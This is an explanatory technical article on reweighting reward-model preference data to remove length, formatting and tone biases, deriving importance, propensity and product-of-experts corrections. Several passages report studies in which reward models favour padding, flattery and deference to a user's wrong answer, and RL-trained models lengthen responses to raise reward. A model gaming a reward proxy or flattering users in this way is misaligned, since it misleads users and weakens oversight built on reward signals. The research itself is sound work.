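# Weighting preference pairs so that reward models do not learn length, formatting or tone

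## Preference pairs and the surface features that predict their labels

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which stands in for a human judgement of the response's quality. Language model developers use these scores because people cannot rate the millions of responses that training produces. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that its responses get higher rewards. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses to the same prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. A flaw in the reward model therefore affects the text that users read.

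Reward models learn from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The label may come from a paid annotator, a user, forum upvotes or another language model. In most datasets the chosen response also tends to be longer, more formatted or warmer in tone, and reward models learn to score those features highly even where they add nothing. One remedy, reweighting, keeps every pair but changes how much each one counts in training, so that length or formatting no longer predicts the label.

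### The Bradley–Terry loss

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that response 1 beats response 2 at σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. The reward margin is the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. Training lowers the average, over all pairs, of

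loss = −log σ(reward margin).

At a margin of zero, the model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. The loss shrinks towards zero as the margin grows and rises almost linearly as the margin becomes more negative.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) lists the rewards that one model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, gave to three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. The correct description, which names quantum superposition, scored 4.48. The same sentence with the wrong term, entanglement, scored 4.47. Adding seven words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong description raised its score to 4.66. The padding therefore raised the reward by 0.19, while the error in physics lowered it by 0.01. If the correct description is the chosen response and the padded one is the rejected response, the margin is 4.48 − 4.66 = −0.18. The model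 then gives the correct description a 0.455 probability of being preferred, and the loss is 0.787. With a margin of +2, the loss would be 0.127.

A pair's influence on training depends on the slope of its loss, which equals σ(margin) − 1. The slope is −0.545 for the padded cat pair and −0.119 at a margin of +2, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most influence. Multiplying a pair's loss by a weight multiplies its influence by the same factor. The loss does not account for why an annotator preferred the chosen response, so the model can lower it by rewarding any property that separates chosen from rejected responses.

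### Aligned pairs, opposed pairs and the meaning of "spurious"

A surface feature is a property of a response that one can measure without judging whether the content is right or useful. Word count is the usual example, and others are bullet points, bold type, emoji and exclamation marks. Measuring tone requires a proxy, such as whether the response contains an affirmative phrase or an expression of doubt.

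The feature difference, d, is the value of the feature in the chosen response minus its value in the rejected one. In the example above, the correct description has 24 words and the padded one 31, so d = −7 for length. A pair is aligned if the chosen response has more of the feature and opposed if it has less, so this pair is opposed for length. The same pair can be aligned for one feature and opposed for another, such as emoji. A feature predicts the label when one kind of pair outnumbers the other, because someone who knew only the feature's value in each response could then guess the chosen one more than half the time.

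Calling such a feature spurious adds a claim about what the reward should depend on. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) defines spurious features as patterns that correlate with correctness in the training set without causally determining it. Counting pairs can establish the correlation but cannot rule out a causal role, since an answer may be longer because it contains a step the reader needs.

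Researchers avoid part of this difficulty by holding the content fixed. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures format bias as the difference in reward between a response in Markdown (the markup that produces headings, lists and bold type) and the same words in plain text. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to length. It requires that length make no difference to the reward once the correctness of the answer is fixed, but allows the two to be related overall.

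### The correlation in the data

The best-known measurements come from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which studied three datasets with different sources of labels. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to open questions. In Stack, upvotes determined which answer to a technical question was preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses in each pair, with instructions to make one of them worse. Always picking the longer response matches the label on 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. These imbalances are modest, since the rule fails on more than a third of pairs even in RLCD.

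Formatting and tone also differ between chosen and rejected responses. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted patterns in both kinds of response across four large datasets. The table below covers three of them, and each cell gives the figure for chosen responses first, then for rejected ones.

| Dataset and source of labels | Mean words | With bold type | With lists | With exclamation marks | With affirmative tone |
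|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Arena (users) | 192 / 160 | 7.6% / 4.5% | 38.8% / 31.7% | 18.5% / 15.8% | 7.3% / 6.5% |
| AlpacaEval (GPT-4) | 325 / 239 | 42.8% / 16.8% | 61.7% / 50.0% | 23.3% / 21.8% | 10.1% / 9.1% |
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | 198 / 175 | 3.2% / 2.6% | 34.5% / 27.9% | 22.5% / 24.0% | 10.9% / 11.7% |

In all three datasets, chosen responses tend to be longer and use more lists. They also tend to have more exclamation marks and a more affirmative tone in the first two datasets, but slightly less of both in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored helpfulness, honesty and other qualities separately before the scores were averaged. Whether a feature is more common in chosen or rejected responses therefore has to be checked for each dataset.

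*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined individual comparisons in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which many open reward models are trained on. When only one of the two responses had list-style structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Separate averages for chosen responses and rejected responses do not show these rates.

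### The correlation in trained models

Singhal and colleagues then trained a reward model on each of their three datasets, sampled eight responses to each test prompt, and computed the correlation between reward and length among those eight.

| Dataset | Accuracy of always picking the longer response | Accuracy of the reward model | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
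| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The correlations are far stronger than the imbalances in the data would suggest. WebGPT has the mildest imbalance but the strongest correlation. The trained model also beats the length rule by the smallest margin on WebGPT, about six points, which suggests that it could learn little from that dataset besides length.

Reward margins during training support the same conclusion. The team measured the model's confidence in each training pair by averaging its reward margin over the epochs after the first. Most averages were near zero, meaning that the model had learned almost nothing about those pairs. When the average was large and positive, the chosen response was usually the longer one. The pairs with large negative averages, on which the model was confident and wrong, were mostly opposed pairs, in which the chosen response was the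 shorter one.

The language model learned the bias through reinforcement learning. On WebGPT, its average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments). Among responses of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained.

Those results describe language models with 7 billion parameters from 2023, and length bias looks different today. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, four of them recent and one an older model built on DeBERTa. Among 64 responses to the same prompt, the average correlation between reward and length ranged from −0.06 to +0.17. When they pooled responses to different prompts from the RewardBench 2 test, the correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.61. Pooling mixes in differences between prompts, so the same-prompt correlations are the better comparison with the 2023 figures of 0.55 to 0.72.

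Length can still bias a reward model when the correlation is small. In a second test, Fein and colleagues used grade-school mathematics problems to check how often each model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one when the correct solution was concise (171 words on average) and when it was verbose (477 words). The DeBERTa model rose from 49.5% with concise solutions to 83.7% with verbose ones, which is the familiar bias towards length. All four recent models did worse with verbose solutions, and the one from the Allen Institute for AI fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and they seem to have overcorrected. Curation on this scale also takes a lot of work. According to *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), one recent series of reward models drew its 26 million training pairs from a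 pool of 40 million.

Reward models are still biased by tone. When Fein and colleagues prefixed a correct answer with an admission of doubt, the models' accuracy dropped by 22.6 percentage points on average. They also measured deference to the user, on questions that each model could otherwise answer. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, the models gave that answer the higher reward in 24% to 63% of cases.

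Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether people share these tastes, using rewritten pairs that differed mainly in one feature: length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Averaged over the five features, the feature difference correlated at +0.36 with the verdicts of reward models and at −0.12 with those of human judges. The human sample was small, at 100 pairs per feature, and the results varied by feature. Reward models were close to the human verdicts on structure and on flattery, where people split about evenly. Language models acting as judges, however, favoured the flattering response roughly 75% to 85% of the time, which matters because such judges now supply many of the labels in preference datasets.

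### How much biased data it takes

The studies so far observe correlations in the data and in the model, but two experiments manipulated the data. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing lists from a filtered version of UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. The model scored text with list formatting higher than the same text without it 51% of the time, close to chance. They then added pairs whose chosen response had a list and whose rejected response was the same text without list formatting. Adding 0.7% raised the figure to 77.5%. For bold type, adding the same share raised it from 57.5% to 88%.

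Shuieh and colleagues tested much larger shares, in language models rather than reward models. They planted spurious patterns in 10% or 90% of the training examples for three tasks: answering questions about a document, solving arithmetic problems and following constraints such as a word limit. In one dataset, the pattern was an irrelevant date that appeared in correct answers but not in incorrect ones. They trained Llama models of three sizes with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate the chosen response, and with two methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO). In total they trained 162 models, one for each combination of nine datasets, two shares, three sizes and three methods.

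Accuracy often, but not always, fell as the share rose from 10% to 90%. The drop was large when every planted answer to a document question was "no answer". In arithmetic, accuracy under DPO and KTO mostly held steady or rose slightly. On most of the document tasks, supervised fine-tuning scored roughly 40% to 48%, compared with 30% to 34% for DPO and KTO.

The mixed result is less surprising given how the cues were planted. A pattern such as the date appears in chosen responses and never in rejected ones, so the planted pairs are all aligned. Going from 10% to 90% makes the cue more common but no more reliable, because there are no planted counterexamples at either level. The list experiment has the same structure, which helps explain how so few pairs had such a large effect. Length in ordinary preference data is different because there are many opposed pairs, which reweighting depends on.

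### RM-Bench and its Hard split

A test set drawn from the same source as the training data has the same bias, so a reward model that relies on length can still score well on it. Liu and colleagues' benchmark, RM-Bench, avoids this by controlling style. It has 1,327 prompts covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. GPT-4o wrote both responses for most prompts, which prevents a reward model from scoring well by recognising a stronger model's style. In chat, the team induced GPT-4o to insert factual errors into its own answers, and human annotators checked both versions. In code and mathematics, they sampled repeatedly and used unit tests or known solutions to find one correct and one incorrect response. In safety, the correct response refuses harmful requests and helpfully answers those that only sound alarming.

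GPT-4o then rewrote each response, giving three versions in all: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. Pairing every chosen version with every rejected version yields nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three splits.

| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
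| **Chosen: detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The Easy split thus consists of aligned pairs, and the Hard split of opposed pairs. Paired responses in the Normal split have the same style but differ somewhat in length. In chat, the detailed correct responses average 351 tokens and the detailed incorrect ones 406. Length gaps in the Hard split can be much wider than is typical in training data. In chat, concise correct responses average 40 tokens, while incorrect responses with Markdown average 489.

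In 2024 Liu and colleagues reported that state-of-the-art reward models reached 46.6% accuracy when style favored the wrong response, below the 50% expected by chance. More recently, Wang and colleagues trained a baseline model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, on the Skywork pairs with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. It scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard. Harmful requests, where the correct response is a refusal, raised the Hard average. Hard accuracy was 96.9% on those requests, but 29.9% in chat, 29.1% in code and 21.4% in mathematics.

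The Hard score can mislead on its own, because a reward model that penalised length would do well on it. Such a model would score poorly on the Easy split, where the correct response is longer or more formatted.

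## The weight that makes a feature independent of the label

Reweighting counts each opposed pair more and each aligned pair less, so that a surface feature no longer predicts the label. Importance weighting, a standard statistical technique, gives the size of each weight.

### Importance weights and the target distribution

Importance weighting estimates an average over one distribution using samples from another. Suppose the training data follow a distribution p, but the developer wants the average loss under a target distribution q. The importance weight of an example x is the ratio of its two probabilities:

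w(x) = q(x) / p(x).

Multiplying each loss by this weight gives the average loss over the target distribution, because Σ p(x) · w(x) · loss(x) = Σ q(x) · loss(x). An example that is twice as common in the target as in the data therefore counts twice. The method fails if something that occurs in the target never occurs in the data, because there is no example to weight. Preference pairs avoid this problem if they have overlap, meaning that both labels occur at every value of the surface feature. For length, the longer response must sometimes be preferred and sometimes rejected at every length gap.

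We put the two responses in each preference pair in random order, and the label records whether the annotator chose response 1 or response 2. For now, d is the feature's value in response 1 minus its value in response 2. The propensity π(d) is the probability that response 1 was chosen, given only d. Since the order is random, each label has probability ½ overall, and π(d) + π(−d) = 1.

The target keeps the feature differences of the data, in the same proportions, but makes the label independent of them. If response 1 is 200 words longer, it is still the chosen one exactly half the time. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, call this the nuisance-randomized distribution. Their example is a set of animal photographs in which cows and penguins are equally likely to stand on grass or on snow. Written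 as products of probabilities, the two distributions are:

data: p(d) · p(label | d) · p(content | label, d)

target: p(d) · ½ · p(content | label, d)

Here "content" means everything else about the prompt and the two responses. Dividing the second line by the first leaves ½ / p(label | d). If the annotator chose response 1, the denominator is π(d). If the annotator chose response 2, it is 1 − π(d), which equals π(−d), and −d is then the feature of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. With d back in its usual meaning of chosen minus rejected, one formula covers both cases:

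w = 1 / (2π(d)).

The same weight can be written in counts. Let n(d) be the number of pairs whose feature difference is d. Among all pairs whose responses differ by that amount in either direction, the share with difference d is n(d) / (n(d) + n(−d)), which estimates π(d). The weight is therefore

w = (n(d) + n(−d)) / (2n(d)).

A pair whose responses have equal amounts of the feature gets a weight of 1.

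A set of 1,000 pairs with 630 aligned and 370 opposed would have close to the length imbalance that Singhal and colleagues found in RLCD. If d records only which response is longer, each aligned pair gets a weight of 1,000 / 1,260 = 0.794 and each opposed pair 1,000 / 740 = 1.351. Each group then has a total weight of 500, so the average weight across all pairs is 1. An aligned pair's weight cannot fall below ½, but an opposed pair's weight grows without limit as opposed pairs become rarer, which affects the variance of training.

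Balancing the two sides overall does not balance them at every value of d. Suppose 600 of the same 1,000 pairs have a small gap in length and 400 have a large one.

| Gap in length | Aligned pairs | Opposed pairs | Weight if aligned | Weight if opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 330 | 270 | 0.909 | 1.111 |
| Large | 300 | 100 | 0.667 | 2.000 |

With these four weights, the longer response wins half the weighted pairs in each row. With the cruder weights of 0.794 and 1.351, it would win 42% of the weighted pairs with a small difference in length and 64% of those with a large difference. A reward model could still lower its loss by rewarding large differences and penalising small ones. The weight therefore has to depend on the size of the difference as well as its sign.

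Other target distributions would also make the label independent of the feature. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) defines an ideal distribution in which every combination of label and spurious attribute is equally common. Small and large gaps would then each make up half of the target, and the weight of an opposed pair with a large gap would rise from 2 to 2.5. Puli and colleagues note that their results hold for any distribution of the feature that covers all its values. If the target keeps the data's proportions of small and large gaps, the weights only have to make the label independent of the gap.

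### The link to inverse-propensity weighting

Epidemiologists use the same weight for a different purpose. If doctors give a drug to 80% of older patients and 30% of younger ones, a plain comparison of treated and untreated patients mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of age. Inverse-propensity weighting divides each patient's contribution by the probability, given their age, of the treatment they received. An older patient counts 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times if they took the drug and 1 / 0.2 = 5 times if they did not. Both weighted groups then have the same mix of ages.

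In preference data, the label corresponds to the treatment and the feature difference to age. The weight 1/(2π(d)) is the inverse of the probability of the pair's actual label, multiplied by ½. The ½ only keeps the average weight at 1, since multiplying every weight by the same constant does not change which reward model minimises the loss. Inverse-propensity weighting and the density ratio are therefore the same method, derived in two ways. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) writes the ratio as P(label) · P(feature) / P(label, feature). This form is symmetric in the label and the feature, so the weight can be read as removing the dependence of either on the other.

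### How weighting changes the best reward margin

The effect on the trained model follows from the log loss. Consider a single prompt with two responses, and suppose that a share s of annotators would prefer response 1. Let m be the reward of response 1 minus that of response 2, and let d again be the feature of response 1 minus that of response 2. Without weights, the expected loss is

−s · log σ(m) − (1 − s) · log σ(−m).

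It is lowest when σ(m) = s, or m = logit s, where logit s = log(s / (1 − s)) is the log-odds. Weighting multiplies the first term by 1/(2π(d)) and the second by 1/(2π(−d)). The odds of s to 1 − s become odds of s/π(d) to (1 − s)/π(−d), and taking logarithms gives the new minimum:

m = logit s − logit π(d).

With this weighting, the best margin is the original best margin minus the log-odds that the feature alone would give. If π = 0.63, as in the example with 1,000 pairs, the best margin is 0.532 lower whenever response 1 is longer.

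| Annotators who prefer the longer response | Best margin without weights | Best margin with weights | Fitted probability for the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 1.000 | 0.468 | 61.5% |
| 63.0% | 0.532 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 55.0% | 0.201 | −0.332 | 41.8% |
| 26.9% | −1.000 | −1.532 | 17.8% |

In the first row, annotators still have reasons to prefer the longer response after the model discounts its length. In the second row, their preference is no stronger than length alone would predict, so the two responses get the same reward. In the third row, a slim majority of annotators prefer the longer response, but the weighted model ranks the shorter one higher. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* that, in general, correcting for a feature reverses the best prediction exactly when the feature alone gives that prediction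 a higher probability than the full input does. The method therefore directly causes some loss of accuracy on ordinary test data, because in such cases the longer response is labeled as preferred more often than not.

This derivation describes the best possible model and assumes unlimited data, accurate propensities and a reward model flexible enough to reach the minimum loss. It also assumes that annotators disagree or that the model cannot fit every label. If a network ranks every training pair correctly and keeps enlarging its margins, the loss approaches zero with or without weights. Singhal and colleagues' reward models were far from that point, with average margins near zero on most training pairs.

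### The same correction as logit adjustment

Subtracting log-odds is an established remedy for a related problem, in which a classifier favours common classes because others are much rarer in its training data. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) correct this by subtracting the logarithm of each class's frequency from its logit, the classifier's score for that class. Developers can do this after training, or they can add the log frequencies to the scores inside the training loss and leave them out when they use the model.

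The team tested both versions of the correction on image datasets. In one variant of CIFAR-10, the most common class was 100 times as frequent as the rarest. Ordinary training gave an error of 27.2%, averaged over the classes. Subtracting after training lowered it to 22.6%, and correcting inside the loss lowered it to 22.3%.

Although those figures concern rare classes of image, the algebra carries over to preference pairs. Putting the correction inside the Bradley–Terry loss gives

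loss = −log σ(reward margin + logit π(d)).

The sum in brackets has to match the annotators' log-odds, so the margin settles at logit s − logit π(d), just as it does with weights. A theorem by Menon and colleagues covers weights, offsets and combinations of the two. In the notation of preference pairs, one picks any positive function δ(d), gives each pair the weight δ(d)/π(d), and adds log δ(d) − log δ(−d) to its margin. Every choice of δ leads to the same optimum. Setting δ = 1 gives weights alone, and setting δ = π gives the offset alone. With δ = √π and π = 0.63, an opposed pair weighs 1.30 times as much as an aligned one, compared with 1.70 times under weights alone, and the offset supplies the other half of the correction.

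Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, come even closer to the case of preference pairs by replacing the frequency of a class with the joint frequency of a class and a spurious attribute. With two labels and d as the attribute, the difference between the two log frequencies is exactly logit π(d). They also argue for the offset when a network can fit all its training examples, because a weight then only multiplies a loss that is already close to zero, whereas the offset requires a larger margin on the examples that go against the correlation. When only 0.5% of the training examples went against the correlation, their method, which also synthesised extra minority examples, beat the best earlier result on coloured handwritten digits by 6.0 percentage points.

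### A product of experts with the same optimum

A product of experts multiplies the probabilities from two predictors and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used it to remove known biases from language datasets. They trained a small predictor on only the biased feature and froze it. They then trained the main model so that the product of the two fitted the labels, and used the main model alone at test time. During training, learning the feature did little to improve the fit, because the frozen predictor already accounted for it.

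For a preference pair, the frozen predictor gives the chosen response a probability of π(d), and the reward model gives it σ(margin). Their rescaled product is

π(d) · σ(m) / [π(d) · σ(m) + π(−d) · σ(−m)] = σ(m + logit π(d)).

The log loss of this product is the offset loss from the previous section, so the best margin is again logit s − logit π(d). He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, arrived at the same loss by training the main model on what the biased predictor leaves unexplained. Xiong and colleagues state more generally that the best main model is proportional to the label's full probability divided by its feature-only probability, whether one weights by the inverse of the feature-only probability or trains a product.

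The two methods still train differently. The table gives the slope of the loss, which determines a pair's influence, at π = 0.63 for aligned pairs and 0.37 for opposed ones.

| Reward margin | Weights: aligned | Weights: opposed | Product: aligned | Product: opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.397 | −0.676 | −0.370 | −0.630 |
| 2 | −0.095 | −0.161 | −0.074 | −0.187 |

Weighting always gives an opposed pair 1.70 times the influence of an aligned pair with the same margin. With the product, the ratio is 1.70 at a margin of zero and rises to 2.54 at a margin of 2. The product avoids very large weights because the slope of its loss never exceeds 1 in absolute value.

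#### When the correlation varies between prompts

Both methods subtract too much where the correlation is weaker than its average. Clark and colleagues built a dataset to show this for the product. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In 80% of examples, they added a token that matched the correct label nine times out of ten. In the other 20%, the token was random. A second marker, visible only to the main model, showed whether the token was random. When it was, the main model gave the token's label an average probability of 22.5%, although an unbiased model would have given it 33%. The main model had learned to cancel the frozen predictor's contribution, so it gave that label too little probability once the predictor was removed.

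A similar problem could arise with length. Suppose annotators choose the longer response 76% of the time for technical questions but 50% of the time in casual chat, and the two kinds of prompt are equally common. The overall propensity is then 0.63. When annotators split evenly on a chat pair, the weighted model would learn a margin of −0.532 for the longer response and give the shorter one a 63% chance of winning. Estimating π separately for each kind of prompt would remove the error.

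Clark and colleagues also tried weighting, and it did poorly in one of their tests, but this is weak evidence against importance weights because they used a different formula. Their weight was one minus the probability that the feature-only predictor gave to the correct label. With two labels, this formula also balances the labels at every value of d. At π = 0.63, for example, the weights are 0.37 and 0.63, whose ratio is again 1.70. The only difference is that it gives less total weight to values of d at which one label dominates. With three labels, the formula no longer balances them. In the test where weighting failed, the added token matched the correct label only 3% of the time, so a model could use it to rule out one of the three answers. Weights of one over the probability would raise that 3% to a third of the total weight, as independence requires, whereas theirs raise it to less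 than 6%.

#### Products of experts in reward models

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) applied a product of experts to length bias in reward models. The main expert was a language model with 7 billion parameters. The second expert, meant to capture length, had 560 million parameters and a higher learning rate. The team added random noise to its input to obscure the meaning of the words, and dropped this expert before reinforcement learning.

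The length bias shrank in tests. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for the model built on BLOOMZ and from 0.26 to 0.24 for the one built on LLaMA. After reinforcement learning, the Alpaca model's responses averaged 586 units instead of 689 on one dataset. Human judges gave the new responses a win rate of 57.5% against those from ordinary training, with ties counted as half a win.

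The equivalence with weighting does not strictly apply to this experiment, because Shen and colleagues trained both experts together and did not restrict the second one to length. The second expert may have learned a good deal about content. Its accuracy rose from 56.4% with 560 million parameters to 66.7% with 7.1 billion, and a larger network should not be much better at comparing two lengths. Anything the second expert learns about quality weakens the training signal for the main expert to learn it too. A frozen predictor that receives only d avoids that risk.

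### When a scalar reward cannot represent the subtraction

A reward model scores each response separately, so its margins must add up. If response A beats B by 0.5 and B beats C by 0.5, then A must beat C by 1. The term logit π(d) is defined for a pair of responses, so it need not obey this rule.

Suppose that annotators find three responses of 100, 200 and 300 words equally good, and that π is 0.63 for the longer response whatever the difference in length. For each comparison taken alone, the weighted loss is then lowest when the shorter response scores 0.532 higher. No set of scores can achieve this for all three comparisons, because two steps of 0.532 would put the shortest response 1.064 above the longest. If the three comparisons are equally common, the loss is lowest with steps of about 0.36. The correction is then too small between responses adjacent in length and too large, at 0.72,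 between the shortest and the longest.

The subtraction fits a scalar reward exactly when the log-odds are proportional to the feature difference, logit π(d) = k · d. The new reward is then the old one minus k times the response's length. If k is 0.005 per word, every extra 100 words lowers a response's reward by 0.5. In this proportional case, weighting amounts to a length penalty whose size comes from the data, and a developer could subtract it from a finished reward model without retraining.

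The opposite mismatch can also occur. If annotators' log-odds are the sum of a difference in quality and a length effect that levels off for large gaps in length, an ordinary reward model cannot represent them, but it can represent the difference in quality that remains after the length effect is subtracted. When the reward model cannot represent the best margins, weights and products may give different reward models, because each method trades off the errors differently.

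### From propensity scores to shortcut removal

In 1983, the statisticians Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin defined the propensity score as the probability of receiving a treatment given a person's recorded characteristics. They proved that adjusting for this one number removes the same bias as adjusting for all those characteristics. For preference pairs, this means d can stand for several features together, such as length, lists and emoji, and the weight still depends only on a single probability.

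An early use of the method in learning from human feedback was in search engines. People mostly click on results near the top of the page, so clicks reflect position as well as relevance. In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) divided each click's contribution by its propensity, the probability that the user had looked at that position. If users look at the fifth result 20% of the time, a click there counts five times. They proved that the weighted clicks give an unbiased estimate of ranking quality as long as every relevant result has some chance of being seen. Their propensity describes whether a judgement is recorded at all, whereas π(d) describes which way a recorded judgement went.

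Schuster, Shah and colleagues used weights to break the link between a surface feature and a label in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019). They studied FEVER, a dataset in which a model must decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. A model given only the claims reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. Annotators had often made false claims by adding a negation, so 83% of the claims containing "did not" had the label "refutes".

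A closed formula like 1/(2π(d)) was not practical because each claim contains many overlapping phrases. Schuster and colleagues instead searched numerically for weights that made every phrase as uninformative as possible about the label, with a penalty on large weights. The weighted share of "refutes" among claims with "did not" fell to 35%, close to the one third expected if the three labels were balanced. With these weights, a BERT model's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 61.6% on new pairs in which the claim alone did not reveal the label, but fell from 86.2% to 84.6% on the ordinary development set.

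*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) applied a product of experts to the same problem and raised BERT's accuracy on the unbiased FEVER test by 9.8 points, about three times the gain from weighting. The shared optimum therefore does not guarantee similar results from finite data. The two methods also differed in more than their loss, since the product used a network that took the whole claim as input, while the weights balanced short phrases.

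Researchers studying shortcut removal developed a general theory of these weights. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in training but may not do so elsewhere. Makar and colleagues consider all distributions that differ only in how the shortcut relates to the label. They prove that the best predictor for the distribution where the two are independent ignores the shortcut and has the same expected loss on all the others. Their proof assumes that the label affects the input and that the relevant part of the input can be separated from the rest. The first assumption fits RLCD, where an instruction to write a worse response came before the text. It fits datasets such as WebGPT less well, because people judged existing text.

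Puli and colleagues show that making a spurious feature, which they call a nuisance, independent of the label may not be enough when the relevant part of the input does not separate cleanly from it. The nuisance no longer predicts the label by itself, but a model may still use it in combination with another input. In their mathematical example, one input is the label minus the nuisance plus noise. A model can use the nuisance to decode that input even under the target distribution, and the resulting predictor can do worse than guessing when the correlation changes. A reward model might likewise use length to interpret the number of facts in a response. Puli and colleagues therefore add a second constraint to the weights, so that the nuisance gives no further information about the label once the model has formed its internal summary of the input. Makar and colleagues also add a constraint,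 which pushes the summaries to have the same distribution at both values of the shortcut, partly to offset the high variance of weighting alone.

Researchers still use this framework. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) also aims for a predictor whose loss does not depend on the link between shortcut and label. Its example uses biographies, where the label is a person's occupation and the shortcut is gender. The method changes the test inputs instead of weighting the training data. A model rewrites each input with a different value of the shortcut and leaves the rest of the content unchanged.

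## When the surface feature also tracks quality

The weights depend on how often the longer response wins, whatever the reason. Raters may prefer length itself, or longer answers may be better, and both can produce the same win rate and therefore the same weights. These weights remove a bias if raters prefer length, but create one if raters were judging quality.

### Two worlds with the same counts

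In each of two imaginary datasets, the longer response wins 63% of the pairs. To keep the arithmetic simple, d records only which response is longer, and one response in every pair is better than the other.

In world A, raters are biased toward longer responses and quality is unrelated to length, so the longer response is the better one half the time. Without the bias, raters would choose the better response 75% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1.099. The bias adds 0.701 to the log-odds that they choose the longer response. Raters therefore choose it 85.8% of the time when it is better and 40.2% of the time when it is worse, or 63% of the time overall.

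In world B, raters judge quality alone. They choose the better response 75% of the time, whether it is the longer or the shorter one. Because the longer response is better in 76% of pairs, they choose it in 0.76 × 0.75 + 0.24 × 0.25 = 63% of pairs.

In both worlds, aligned pairs get a weight of 0.794 and opposed pairs get 1.351, which lowers the longer response's best margin by 0.532.

| World | The longer response is | Raters who choose it | Best margin without weights | Best margin with weights | Margin from quality alone |
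|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | better | 85.8% | 1.800 | 1.267 | 1.099 |
| A | worse | 40.2% | −0.398 | −0.930 | −1.099 |
| B | better | 75.0% | 1.099 | 0.566 | 1.099 |
| B | worse | 25.0% | −1.099 | −1.631 | −1.099 |

In world A, weighting removes 0.532 of the 0.701 bias and leaves 0.169. Some bias remains because averaging over quality shrinks log-odds. The logistic curve is steepest at 50%, so the bias changes fewer choices when quality already strongly favours one response. The overall share of 63% therefore understates the bias. If raters responded less to quality and chose the better response only 60% of the time, a bias of 0.554 would produce the same 63% share, and weighting would leave 0.022.

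World B has no length bias to remove, so weighting adds a penalty of 0.532 for being longer. The longer response is still better in 71% of the weighted pairs, but it is preferred in only half of them. A reward model can fit such data only by penalizing length.

Determining whether raters prefer longer responses because they are longer or because they are better requires more information, such as a measure of quality or pairs of responses with the same content at different lengths.

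### What a linear reward model learns

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, give a formula for how much weight a model puts on a spurious feature. They analyse DPO for a model whose reward is a weighted sum of features, and training an ordinary linear reward model is a special case. Core features determine how good a response really is, while spurious features do not affect its quality but may correlate with it. With quality as the only core feature and length as the only spurious one, the result depends on five averages over the preference pairs, all based on chosen minus rejected:

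- μc and μs, the mean differences in quality and in length;
- Σcc and Σss, the mean squares of those differences;
- Σsc, the mean of their product, which is positive when longer responses tend to be better.

As long as reward margins are small, σ(m) is close to ½ + m/4, and the loss is lowest when

Σcc · θc + Σsc · θs = 2μc / β

Σsc · θc + Σss · θs = 2μs / β.

Here θc and θs are the weights that the model gives to quality and length, and β is a DPO setting that equals 1 for an ordinary reward model. Solving for the weight on length gives

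θs = (2/β) · (Σcc · μs − Σsc · μc) / (Σcc · Σss − Σsc²).

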